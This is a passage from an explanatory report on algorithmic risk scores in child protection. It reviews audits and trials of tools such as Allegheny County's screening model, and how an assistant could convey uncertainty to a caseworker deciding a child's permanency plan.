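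The auditors also examined data related to disability. The version of the model they studied recorded whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services, which treat mental illness and addiction. Among people whose records were identical in every other respect the model considered, those with a behavioural health record attached to the case scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15, where there is no default, to 18, where the default is to investigate. Families who pay for private treatment don't appear in these records.

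Some of the variables can never change in a family's favour. If a parent has ever been in the county jail, the record stays, whatever the charge and however long ago it was. The jail variable applied to 65% of households with a Black member and 40% of others. The auditors rebuilt the model without the behavioural health data, the juvenile probation data and the variables recording whether someone had ever been in a given system. With all three groups removed, the AUC fell by less than one percentage point. The county could therefore have left out the most contested data with very little loss of accuracy, at least by the developers' own measure.

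The developers tested race as an input and left it out because it barely improved accuracy. They acknowledged that other inputs, such as criminal justice records, are closely correlated with race. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, an account by the audit's statisticians, incorrectly lists race as an input.

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. Responding to similar criticism in 2019, the county maintained that using a service does not in itself raise a score, and that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. That response concerned version 1 and doesn't address the auditors' finding about behavioural health records in a later version. In Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Erin Dalton, the director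 of the county's human services department, said it was considering adding private insurance data to capture more about higher-income families. The manager of the hotline staff acknowledged that people who rely on public services would get higher scores than white middle-class families who have less contact with those services.

The county's better argument is that the alternatives are also flawed. Before 2016, its screeners had no scoring tool, and they investigated almost half of the reports that the model would have ranked lowest and dismissed a quarter of those it would have ranked highest. In California, researchers compared a similar model with the questionnaire that caseworkers fill in by hand. Among the 7% of children each method rated most at risk, 75% of those the model picked entered foster care and 33% had a confirmed allegation of abuse, compared with 50% and 13% of those the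 questionnaire picked. This is good evidence that a model can sort reports better than a questionnaire. But both outcomes come from the agency's own records, so the comparison can't show how much of the model's advantage comes from detecting harm and how much from predicting what the agency will do.

The audit appeared during a federal inquiry. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported in *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) that civil rights lawyers at the Justice Department were looking into the tool for possible discrimination against families with disabilities, after several complaints the previous autumn. The Associated Press later described this as an investigation, and also reported that the tool's developers say their work is transparent and their models public. In March 2023 a county spokesman declined to answer detailed questions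 about the inquiry's status, according to KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster. Neither the department nor the county appears to have announced an outcome since, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still open. An assistant should not tell a caseworker that the government has cleared the tool or found it unlawful.

### Tools that predict something else

Illinois's child welfare agency used a commercial tool that directly estimated a child's chance of death or serious injury, and dropped it in 2017. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the tool had given more than 4,000 children a probability of 90% or higher. If those figures had been right, at least 3,600 of the children would have died or suffered a serious injury. Such events are so rare that a caseworker should suspect an error in any tool that rates them as nearly certain for thousands of children.

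New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a model at a later stage, to select open investigations for extra review by a quality assurance team. The model predicts confirmed physical or sexual abuse, which is a closer measure of harm than removal, though it still depends on what investigators find and record. A review is also a much smaller step than a removal, so a false alarm does less damage.

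The tool closest to the decision in Mia's case was an algorithm Oregon piloted to help decide when foster children could go home. The state had paused it by the time the Associated Press reported on it in 2022. A hotline score can't substitute for such a tool, because its developers never tested it on decisions about returning children home.

### Mia's score of 18

Nine months ago, Mia's score of 18 was a forecast that she might enter foster care, and she then did. The caseworker already knows this, so the forecast adds no certainty. Using the score as further evidence against the mother would count the same history twice.

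A high score doesn't set Mia apart from other children in foster care. When the Allegheny developers tested version 2, the high-risk flag covered about 54% of the reports that led to a child's placement, so an 18 is ordinary among removed children, and some of them later go home safely. The score may still be relevant, because the developers wanted it to capture long-term risk, and a family with many earlier reports may well have a harder time after a child returns. But the records behind the score may be more useful. If it was high because of three earlier reports, the caseworker can read them and find out what happened.

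The score also can't supply the probability that the threshold formula needs, because Mia could have a high chance of removal in the month of the overdose and a low chance of injury a year later. And it can't help the caseworker compare adoption with guardianship, since a hotline model has no data on how children fare under each plan.

Language models may be prone to this kind of overreach. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal conclusion in at least 92% of trials when asked to assess the evidence as an academic would, but in 18% or fewer when asked for practical advice on the same evidence. When Okumura then told them to reconsider the causal relationships, at least 71% of the answers became cautious. The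 scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the rates may differ for child protection. But a caseworker who mentions a risk score of 18 and asks which plan to choose is also asking for practical advice based on a correlation.

When Mia's caseworker quotes the score, the assistant should first find out which tool produced it and what event that tool predicts. If the county's documents confirm that the tool works like Allegheny's, the assistant could reply: "The 18 was an estimate, made on the day of the call, of Mia's chance of entering foster care within two years. She has since entered foster care. The score doesn't estimate whether she would be safe with her mother today, and it can't help you choose between adoption and guardianship. I would leave it out of the reasons for your plan. The earlier reports behind it may still matter, so it's worth checking what each one alleged and what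 the investigator found."

If the caseworker asks how high an 18 is, the assistant can explain that the score is a rank and say how many of every 100 children with that score entered foster care, if the county has published that figure. The assistant should also ask whether the call named any other children. If Mia had an older brother in the household, the 18 might be his score rather than hers.

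## How caseworkers respond to algorithmic advice

A risk score affects a family only through the people who see it. Since 2016, researchers have recorded American child protection staff discussing these scores, compared their decisions with and without a score, and run randomised trials. Most of these studies are about screening, and none cover adoption or language models. They still show how often staff notice a wrong score, and how a score can help even when hardly anyone follows it.

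### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Mia's caseworker makes an error of commission if the assistant tells her that the mother missed two drug tests and she repeats this in her plan, although a letter in the file shows that the mother took both. She makes an error of omission if the assistant's summary of the file leaves out that nobody has interviewed the father and she doesn't notice.

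Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants. A caseworker who has found the assistant reliable for months may stop opening the documents it summarizes. This does no harm as long as the summaries are right, so she and her supervisor are unlikely to notice the habit.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, people may reject its advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, such as a pilot working out what is wrong with an aircraft, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts of what people will do. Mia's caseworker has to diagnose whether the mother is using drugs now and forecast whether she will relapse next year. The caseworker might trust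 the assistant too much on the first question and too little on the second.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The share of advice a caseworker follows can't measure this. Suppose an assistant advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. One caseworker accepts all 80 correct answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 64 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both follow the assistant's advice 80 times, but only the first can tell good advice from bad.

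Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if they know which advice was wrong. In child protection they rarely know this, because nobody sees what would have happened to the child under a different decision. A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers an unusual opportunity to measure it.

### When the Allegheny software showed wrong scores

For a long time after Allegheny's tool launched in August 2016, some of its searches of family records wrongly returned zero, so a family with earlier reports could appear to have none. Hotline staff did not know about the fault. The county later recalculated the scores with the correct records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the two sets for 11,802 reports. Most of the scores shown to staff had been right or nearly right, but some were wrong by many points.

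Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. At the time, reports that fell under the default to investigate were labeled "mandatory screen-in". Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the reports whose recalculated scores qualified them for this label, and afterward they investigated 71%.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' later decisions suggest that staff had noticed real differences between the families. Investigators offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score in this range was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Even when the score on screen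 was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a report that should have carried the mandatory label as one that did.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, and 57% of those where the label was a mistake. So they were somewhat more sceptical of wrong labels, but still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly flagged. They would have investigated some of these families without any label, so not all of these investigations were errors of commission. Among lower scores, staff treated those that were too high much like correct ones.

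The fault may explain part of this difference, because it mostly left out records that staff could still find in the county's databases. Other mismatches arose because the facts changed later, for example when the agency decided that a different adult was the likely abuser, and nobody could have spotted those on the day of the call. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only the score the model would have produced with complete records.

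De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did so well. Staff heard the caller's account and could open the original records, and many had screened reports for years without a score. The tool also gave them a score with no explanation. If it had listed the records behind the score, staff might have noticed that some were missing, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the databases.

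### Newer and more experienced staff

Staff who join an agency after a tool arrives have never done the job without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines whether this matters, using the decisions of 76 Allegheny hotline workers between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior, meaning they had screened at least 300 reports before the tool launched and at least 300 after. Sixteen had started after the launch, and 49 were temporary or occasional screeners.

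All three groups handled reports with similar scores, averaging about 13. Senior staff recommended more investigations at almost every score, and less experienced staff followed the scores more closely. This could mean newer staff relied too much on the tool, or senior staff ignored useful information. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no reliable measure of which children were in danger. There were also only eleven senior workers, so the habits of a few could have affected the result.

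Experience made no detectable difference to how well staff compensated for the faulty scores. This is reassuring, but the newer staff worked in the same office as people who had learned to screen by reading the records. An agency where nobody has that experience may be more vulnerable to faulty scores. Child protection agencies lose staff quickly, so those that use language models to write case summaries could similarly end up with mostly caseworkers who have never written one themselves.

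### What teams say about a score

Douglas County filmed the meetings where its teams decided which reports to investigate, so Eiermann and colleagues could hear what staff said about the risk scores. Research assistants transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. Those teams opened it after reading and discussing the report. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report.

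When a score matched what caseworkers already thought, they moved on to the next report. They found middling scores useless. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what to make of it. When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. They pointed out that it relied on old records and not the current allegation, or that it could not distinguish a parent who drinks from one who drives a child while drunk. Some of these objections were sound, but others were guesses, because many staff did not know what data the tool used. They often assumed that it counted parents' criminal records, which it did not.

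The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. One team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which nobody had been able to rule out as a sign of abuse. Another team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency was already dealing with an earlier report about the same child. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling the earlier report and suggested combining the two investigations.

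This is neither automation bias nor appropriate reliance. The transcripts contain no example of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team. If the tool and the team had overlooked the same danger, the score would only have made the team more confident. Mia's caseworker could make the same mistake by treating the assistant's agreement as a second opinion, when the assistant has only read the notes she wrote.

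The meetings took place soon after the tool arrived, and staff knew researchers would watch them. A larger trial in the same county, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), found slightly shorter discussions and slightly more investigations of high-scoring reports. The pandemic disrupted the trial, leaving it too small to detect effects on children.

Another study suggests that even a modest influence from algorithmic advice may not last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data contain 129,479 records, each covering one child in one report, but the main analysis uses only 6,845 of them.

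Teams that used the tool investigated low- and medium-risk reports about nine percentage points less often in the analysis with the most statistical controls, though the evidence for this difference is weak. They also sent more of the lower-risk families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. The tool did not increase investigations of high-risk reports. These effects faded after the first months, even though staff were consulting the score more often. Staff may have learned from the score or stopped caring about it.

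The comparison between morning and afternoon meetings is weak. The researchers couldn't check how the two differed before the tool was introduced, because the time records were unreliable. Once the tool was in use, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Something other than the tool may explain much of that gap.

The county's display also showed a coloured category beside each number. Reports just above the boundary between "high" and "very high", where the colour changed from orange to red, were more likely to lead to an investigation than nearly identical reports just below it. Most of the other boundaries had no detectable effect. An assistant that calls a family "very high risk" could also make an investigation more likely.

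### Two randomised trials

The trial by Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. It found 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury when teams had access to a score. Software randomly chose which households would have a score available, and each household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. Teams of about five people heard the whole report read aloud, saw the score if there was one, and then talked until they agreed. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

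The 21% figure is uncertain. Children in the comparison group averaged 0.17 injury admissions, and the estimated reduction from access to the score was about 0.03. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence is slightly stronger for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, where that probability is just under 5%. When staff tried to open a child's score but it was temporarily unavailable, the child's outcomes were similar to those of the comparison group, which suggests that the score itself mattered.

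The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They were about as likely to investigate a child with a low score as one with a high score, whether or not they could see the score. There were good reasons for this. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the score, and the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit to those children might have added little.

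Teams with access to the score got better at choosing which families to visit. Children whose reports they closed had fewer harmful hospital visits afterward than similar children in the comparison group. When investigators did visit, they found injuries on about 11% of children if the team had the score and 6% if it did not. Grimon and Mills also estimated how the county would have done if it had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule would probably have done no better than the teams did with the score.

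The second trial had a different result. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see a risk score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services. Little changed for children at lower risk, and the agency received fewer new reports of maltreatment.

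This trial is the closest to the decisions in Mia's case, because it shows that a score can affect whether a child is removed from home. The drop in new reports is encouraging, but the placements themselves may explain part of it, since children in foster care no longer live with the parents someone might report. If the Northampton tool predicts foster care, as Allegheny's does, then placing more high-scoring children in care will make its predictions look more accurate, even if those children would have been safe at home.

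### Effects on racial disparities

Critics fear that scores based on past records will direct more investigations at Black families. That risk depends heavily on whether staff use the score as one piece of information or follow it as a rule. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares these possibilities using Allegheny County's records from January 2015 to May 2018. Its hypothetical rule, which the county never adopted, would have required an investigation of every report that scored 15 or more.

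| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The score alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The rule would have more than doubled the gap that staff produced with the tool. A cut-off of 15 gives one of the widest gaps, but the rule produced a wider gap than staff did at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 to 20. The much smaller drop from 11.3 to 9 points is weak evidence that the tool helped, because other things in the county may have changed over the same period.

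Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine hotline caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why staff departed from the scores. Most thought the tool gave high scores to families who relied on public services, and they adjusted for this. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so visiting the home would achieve nothing. Another planned to override a default against investigating because the mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medication. Several staff said they never considered race, but five caseworkers did because they believed that people report Black families more readily for harmless behaviour.

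Black families have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for that contact also narrowed the racial gap. One supervisor called this "not the intention, just the outcome." A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because families may differ in how much help they need, and equal rates of investigation could still include many wrong decisions about both groups.

Other studies of screening mostly agree. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found that Allegheny's tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals. That study essentially compared the periods before and after the tool arrived. Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff investigated more Black children than white children with the same displayed score, but that other features of the reports explained the difference,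 including the software fault, which was more likely to inflate white children's scores.

In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But this result is based on very few children, since only 170 in the trial were Black and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The trial also suggests that following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than staff carried out on their own. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

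The evidence on poverty is less reassuring. Haim and Vaithianathan describe two studies of tools that agencies used after deciding to investigate. In one, by Parker and colleagues (2022), investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities shrank in others. The other, by Eiermann (2024), covered 121 counties and found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families. An agency that checked only for racial disparities could miss an increase in intervention in poorer families.

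### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions of people in different situations.

| Study | Who saw the score | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff and supervisors | Displayed scores and recalculated scores | Whether staff noticed errors |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hotline staff and supervisors | Staff decisions and a rule based on the score | Racial gap in investigations |
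| Eiermann and colleagues | Teams, after a first discussion | Scores and recorded conversations | Whether teams changed their minds |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams in morning meetings | Morning and afternoon meetings | Investigations and their type |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams, after hearing the report | Randomly chosen households with and without a score | Hospital visits |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors overseeing cases | A randomised comparison with and without a score | Placements, services and new reports |

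The stage of the case limits what a score can change. A screening team can only send an investigator or close the report, and legal rules determine many of those choices. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny may influence what happens to a family for months. This difference could explain why the highest scores led to more placements in Northampton County but not to more investigations in Colorado.

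The number of people involved may also matter, because in a team one person can object when another trusts the score too much. In Allegheny, supervisors review each report after a caseworker does, and staff often ask colleagues at nearby desks for an opinion. Grimon and Mills found some signs that access to the score reduced disparities more in larger teams, although the county did not assign team sizes at random. A caseworker who consults an assistant alone has no colleague to object, so the good results from team meetings may not apply to her.

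Timing could be another reason. Teams in Douglas County saw the score after they had discussed the report and already had a view to defend, whereas teams in the Colorado trial saw it before their discussion. No study has compared the two orders in child protection, but experiments on anchoring suggest that the order matters.

The studies also measured different outcomes, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers almost never changed their minds, while Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital visits. Both could be true, because a score could help a team notice an important detail early in its discussion without anyone announcing a change of mind. Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny's tool predicted placements and new reports better than staff did, but staff were also trying to judge whether a child was in immediate danger,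 which those outcomes don't measure.

Some of the researchers helped build the tools. Vaithianathan, who led the Allegheny team, co-wrote both the Rittenhouse study and the study of morning meetings. Vaithianathan's research centre also developed the tools used in Douglas County and in the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but their trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan co-leads. Eiermann and colleagues did not help develop the Douglas County tool. These connections are a good reason for independent replications, but they don't fully explain the pattern of results. Vaithianathan co-wrote the paper that reports small and fading effects. Grimon and Mills chose their hospital measures in advance and used records that the developers did not have.

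### How a score may free attention

The most puzzling result is that children in Colorado did better although the teams hardly followed the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by freeing up the teams' attention. A team has a few minutes to search through years of disorganised records, understand a new allegation and decide whether the two are connected. The score condenses the records into one number, so the team can put less effort into piecing together the family's history and more into understanding the new allegation, which the score leaves out.

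The teams' notes give this idea some support. When a score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". With a score available, children's outcomes also improved in difficult cases, where the notes contained words like "unclear" or "unknown" or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, but barely changed in simpler ones. The two changed decisions in Douglas County fit the same pattern, because in both a high score prompted somebody to reconsider facts the team already had.

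This evidence is suggestive at best. Counting words is a crude way to measure attention, and a computer model that used the notes to predict whether a team had seen a score did only slightly better than chance. The score didn't shorten the discussions, so any effort it saved went into other parts of the same conversation. Any reminder to consider the family's history might also have worked as well as the score.

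It may have helped that the tool could not use the text of new reports. The county did not upload that text to the state's servers, and the agency also wanted staff to have information that the tool lacked, so that they would keep using their own judgement. Grimon and Mills cite research by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people and algorithms work best together when the people are better at some part of the task and know which part.

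A language model removes this clear division of labour because it can read and comment on the caller's account, the visit notes and the history. Staff in Douglas County could dismiss a score because it did not reflect the current allegation. Mia's caseworker can't dismiss the assistant's advice for that reason, since it has read every page she has. She may therefore find it harder to disagree, even when the assistant has misunderstood something.

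The caseworker may also be less likely to catch the assistant's mistakes. Because Allegheny's staff were still looking at the original records, they noticed many scores that were too low. If the assistant summarises Mia's file, the caseworker may never open the document that contains a fact the summary left out. Unlike a bare score, the summary will also come with reasons, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can mislead people as well as help them.

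An agency could deliberately restore some of this division of work. The assistant could organise the history and show where each fact comes from, while the caseworker concentrates on what she has seen and what has recently changed. Researchers would need to test whether this works with a language model. The benefit might be smaller than in Colorado, because Mia's caseworker has five weeks rather than fifteen minutes, so she has time to read the important documents herself.

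In Mia's case, the assistant could list the dated events since the overdose, name the source document for each one, and add: "This list covers only what is in the file. You have seen Mia with her mother and her grandmother, and I haven't. Did you notice anything on your visits that isn't in your notes or doesn't fit this list? Could you also check any entry against the original document before you rely on it in your plan?"

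## How the assistant should convey uncertainty

Suppose Mia's caseworker asks which plan to choose and the assistant replies, "I'm not certain, but adoption may be the better option." The reply is honest but not very useful, because the assistant hasn't said why it is uncertain. It could be missing a fact, misreading the file, guessing about next year, or taking a side in a disagreement about what a child needs. Each calls for a different response from the caseworker.

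### Four sources of uncertainty

When uncertainty exists because nobody has gathered the facts, the assistant should name the missing fact rather than estimate something a phone call could settle. For example, it could say, "Nobody has interviewed Mia's father, so I can't tell whether he or his relatives could look after her."

Uncertainty also comes from the assistant's own mistakes. A language model can mix up two people in a file, misread a date or get a law wrong. The caseworker can often look up the right answer, so the assistant should say where to check: "I believe your state lets a grandmother become guardian without ending the mother's rights, but I may be wrong, so please check with the agency's lawyer."

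The future stays uncertain even when the file is complete and the assistant has read it correctly. More checking won't remove that uncertainty, so the caseworker has to plan for more than one outcome. The assistant could write, "Nobody can know whether Mia's mother will relapse next year, so a plan for return should include who will care for Mia if that happens."

People also disagree about what standard of parenting is good enough. Evidence cannot settle this, and a percentage would make no sense. The assistant should say that this is a question of values and who should decide it: "If Mia's mother can keep her safe only with daily help from the grandmother, people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether that is good enough, and that judgement belongs to you, your supervisor and the court."

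*Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) points out that when a social worker calls a child "at risk", the phrase is partly a forecast and partly a moral judgement that the parents' behaviour is unacceptable and somebody should act. If the assistant writes that a child "would be at risk at home", the caseworker can't tell how much of that is a prediction she could test and how much is a moral judgement she could reject.

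The first and third sources of uncertainty can produce the same number, such as the 40% chance of an unsafe return in the earlier example, but only missing facts gave the caseworker a reason to wait. If an assistant gives only the number, she can't tell whether she has that reason.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated assistant gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. One case can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Testing calibration also requires forecasts that specify an event and a period, such as "Mia will re-enter foster care within 12 months of going home".

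An assistant can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful. If 30 of every 100 children who go home later return to care, an assistant that gave every child a 30% chance of returning would be perfectly calibrated, but it would tell a caseworker nothing about which children were more likely to return.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For one question, it is

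Σ (f − o)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, and o is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Researchers average this over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2.

Suppose the assistant gives an 80% chance that Mia's mother will attend the next hearing and a 20% chance that she won't. If she doesn't attend, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

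| Stated chance that she attends | Score if she attends | Score if she stays away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

A forecaster can't expect to improve this score by sounding more or less sure than the evidence warrants. If mothers like Mia's attend 80% of their hearings, saying 80% every time gives an average score of 0.32, where lower is better. Saying 100% gives 0.40 and saying 50% gives 0.50, so in this example needless hedging scores even worse than false certainty.

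The Brier score doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters. An assistant that predicts a 20% chance of injury for a child who is then injured scores 1.28, the same as one that predicts an 80% chance for a child who is not injured. A good score is evidence of good forecasting, but the caseworker still has to weigh the harms.

### ChatGPT and 581 social workers

Wilkins and Benett, of Cardiff University, used this score to compare ChatGPT with social workers. The twelve referrals came from one English local authority in 2020. In one, a mental health nurse was worried about an 11-year-old boy whose uncle was using and selling drugs in the family home. The researchers told ChatGPT to act as an experienced child protection social worker and answer each question with a number from 0 to 100. The social workers had answered the same questions in an earlier survey.

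ChatGPT scored 0.42 and the social workers averaged 0.49, where lower is better. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065), so the result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Individual social workers scored from 0.22 to 1.55, so the best of them did far better than ChatGPT. Wilkins and Benett count ChatGPT as more accurate on eleven referrals, but on one of these the published scores are equal to two decimal places. ChatGPT did clearly worse than the social workers on a police referral about possible sexual exploitation.

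Neither side did much better than guessing. Each referral came with three yes-or-no questions and two questions with four possible answers. Giving each of the four answers a 25% chance scores 0.75. Somebody who spread the probabilities evenly on every question would therefore have scored about 0.60 overall, assuming the yes-or-no questions used the two-outcome scale.

The spread between individuals' scores may be partly luck, because a person who answers only a few questions can easily get an extreme score. The social workers gave 21,193 judgements, an average of about 36 each for a set of 60 questions, so many of them can't have answered everything.

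The comparison also favours ChatGPT by setting it against the average score of people working alone, whereas child protection decisions usually involve several people. If a team averages its members' probabilities, its Brier score can't be worse than the members' average score and is usually better, so ChatGPT might have scored worse than a team of five.

Wilkins and Benett suggest that the social workers may have tired of reading referrals, or may have answered the slightly different question of what they themselves would do. All of the social workers had volunteered, and only about a quarter worked in child in need or child protection teams.

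The study's most important limit is its choice of questions. More than half of the 60 questions were about what the authorities would do, such as whether the council would hold a strategy meeting or the child would come into care. Others were about whether a father would accept a visit or a mother would attend an appointment. None were about whether anybody would hurt the child. A forecaster could do well by knowing how English councils usually respond to referrals. Using removal as a proxy for harm has the same weakness.

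The model was GPT-3.5, which newer models replaced long ago, so its score can't show how accurate a current assistant would be. Later comparisons are scarce, and the 2025 and 2026 entries in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography include no other study that directly compares a chatbot with social workers.

The nearest later work, *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessment tasks* (2026), tested different skills. It used newer models to judge from child protection reports whether parents had cooperated. The largest model was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for an earlier approach. This tested reading, because the evidence was already in the report. The model was right about mothers 93% of the time and about fathers 85% of the time, and the paper links this gap to caseworkers' stronger focus on mothers. An assistant may therefore need to be more tentative when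 it draws conclusions about a father from a file.

A pilot study from criminal justice, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared human experts with language models on invented cases. The models consistently gave higher risk scores. Because the cases had no real outcomes, the study can't show whether the experts' scores were too low or the models' too high. But if a child protection assistant also scored risk higher than experts do, its errors would push caseworkers towards removal.

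### How people react to stated uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated assistant has to use words that a caseworker will understand as intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Even phrases that look like synonyms had quite different effects, with reliance at 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain". If an agency updates its assistant and the phrasing changes, a caseworker could think the evidence has changed too.

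In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". People in this group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answers without hedges (74.8% compared with 80.9%), and they answered more questions correctly (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

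The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People who never saw the AI, and nearly always searched for themselves, got 74.2% right, so the hedges only offset the harm done by a very unreliable AI.

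This result is encouraging for the second source of uncertainty, because Mia's caseworker can look up a guardianship rule just as these people looked up a medical fact. It is much less encouraging for the third, because she can't look up whether Mia's mother will relapse.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it is better to show exactly which parts of an answer are doubtful, in a study with 192 people and similar medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw shading on individual words, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

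None of the three uncertainty displays made people more accurate. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% in the group without uncertainty information. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of answers instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. People seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The displays looked very different, so the level of detail may not fully explain the differences in results, and the scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Still, an assistant that attaches a confidence score to every sentence about Mia could make her caseworker less careful.

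The largest of these experiments found only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers carried a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. People rated answers marked low-confidence almost as accurate as those marked high-confidence (3.62 versus 3.77 on a five-point scale). After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

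Mia's caseworker may not learn for years whether a plan was right, and she will never see how the other plan would have gone. People who use a weather app can learn how far to trust an 80% forecast, but she has almost no way to learn how far to trust the assistant's estimates. She may therefore never revise the first impression she gets from the assistant's wording.

### General hedging and specific doubts

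If an assistant hedges every answer, a caseworker can't use the hedges to tell which answers are wrong. The hedges can only make the caseworker more or less willing to accept all of them. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and a caseworker accepts 90% of unhedged advice and 60% of hedged advice. Hedging everything would reduce the wrong advice the caseworker accepts from about 18 pieces to 12, but it would also reduce the right advice accepted from about 72 pieces to 48.

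| Where the hedges appear | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72 | 18 |
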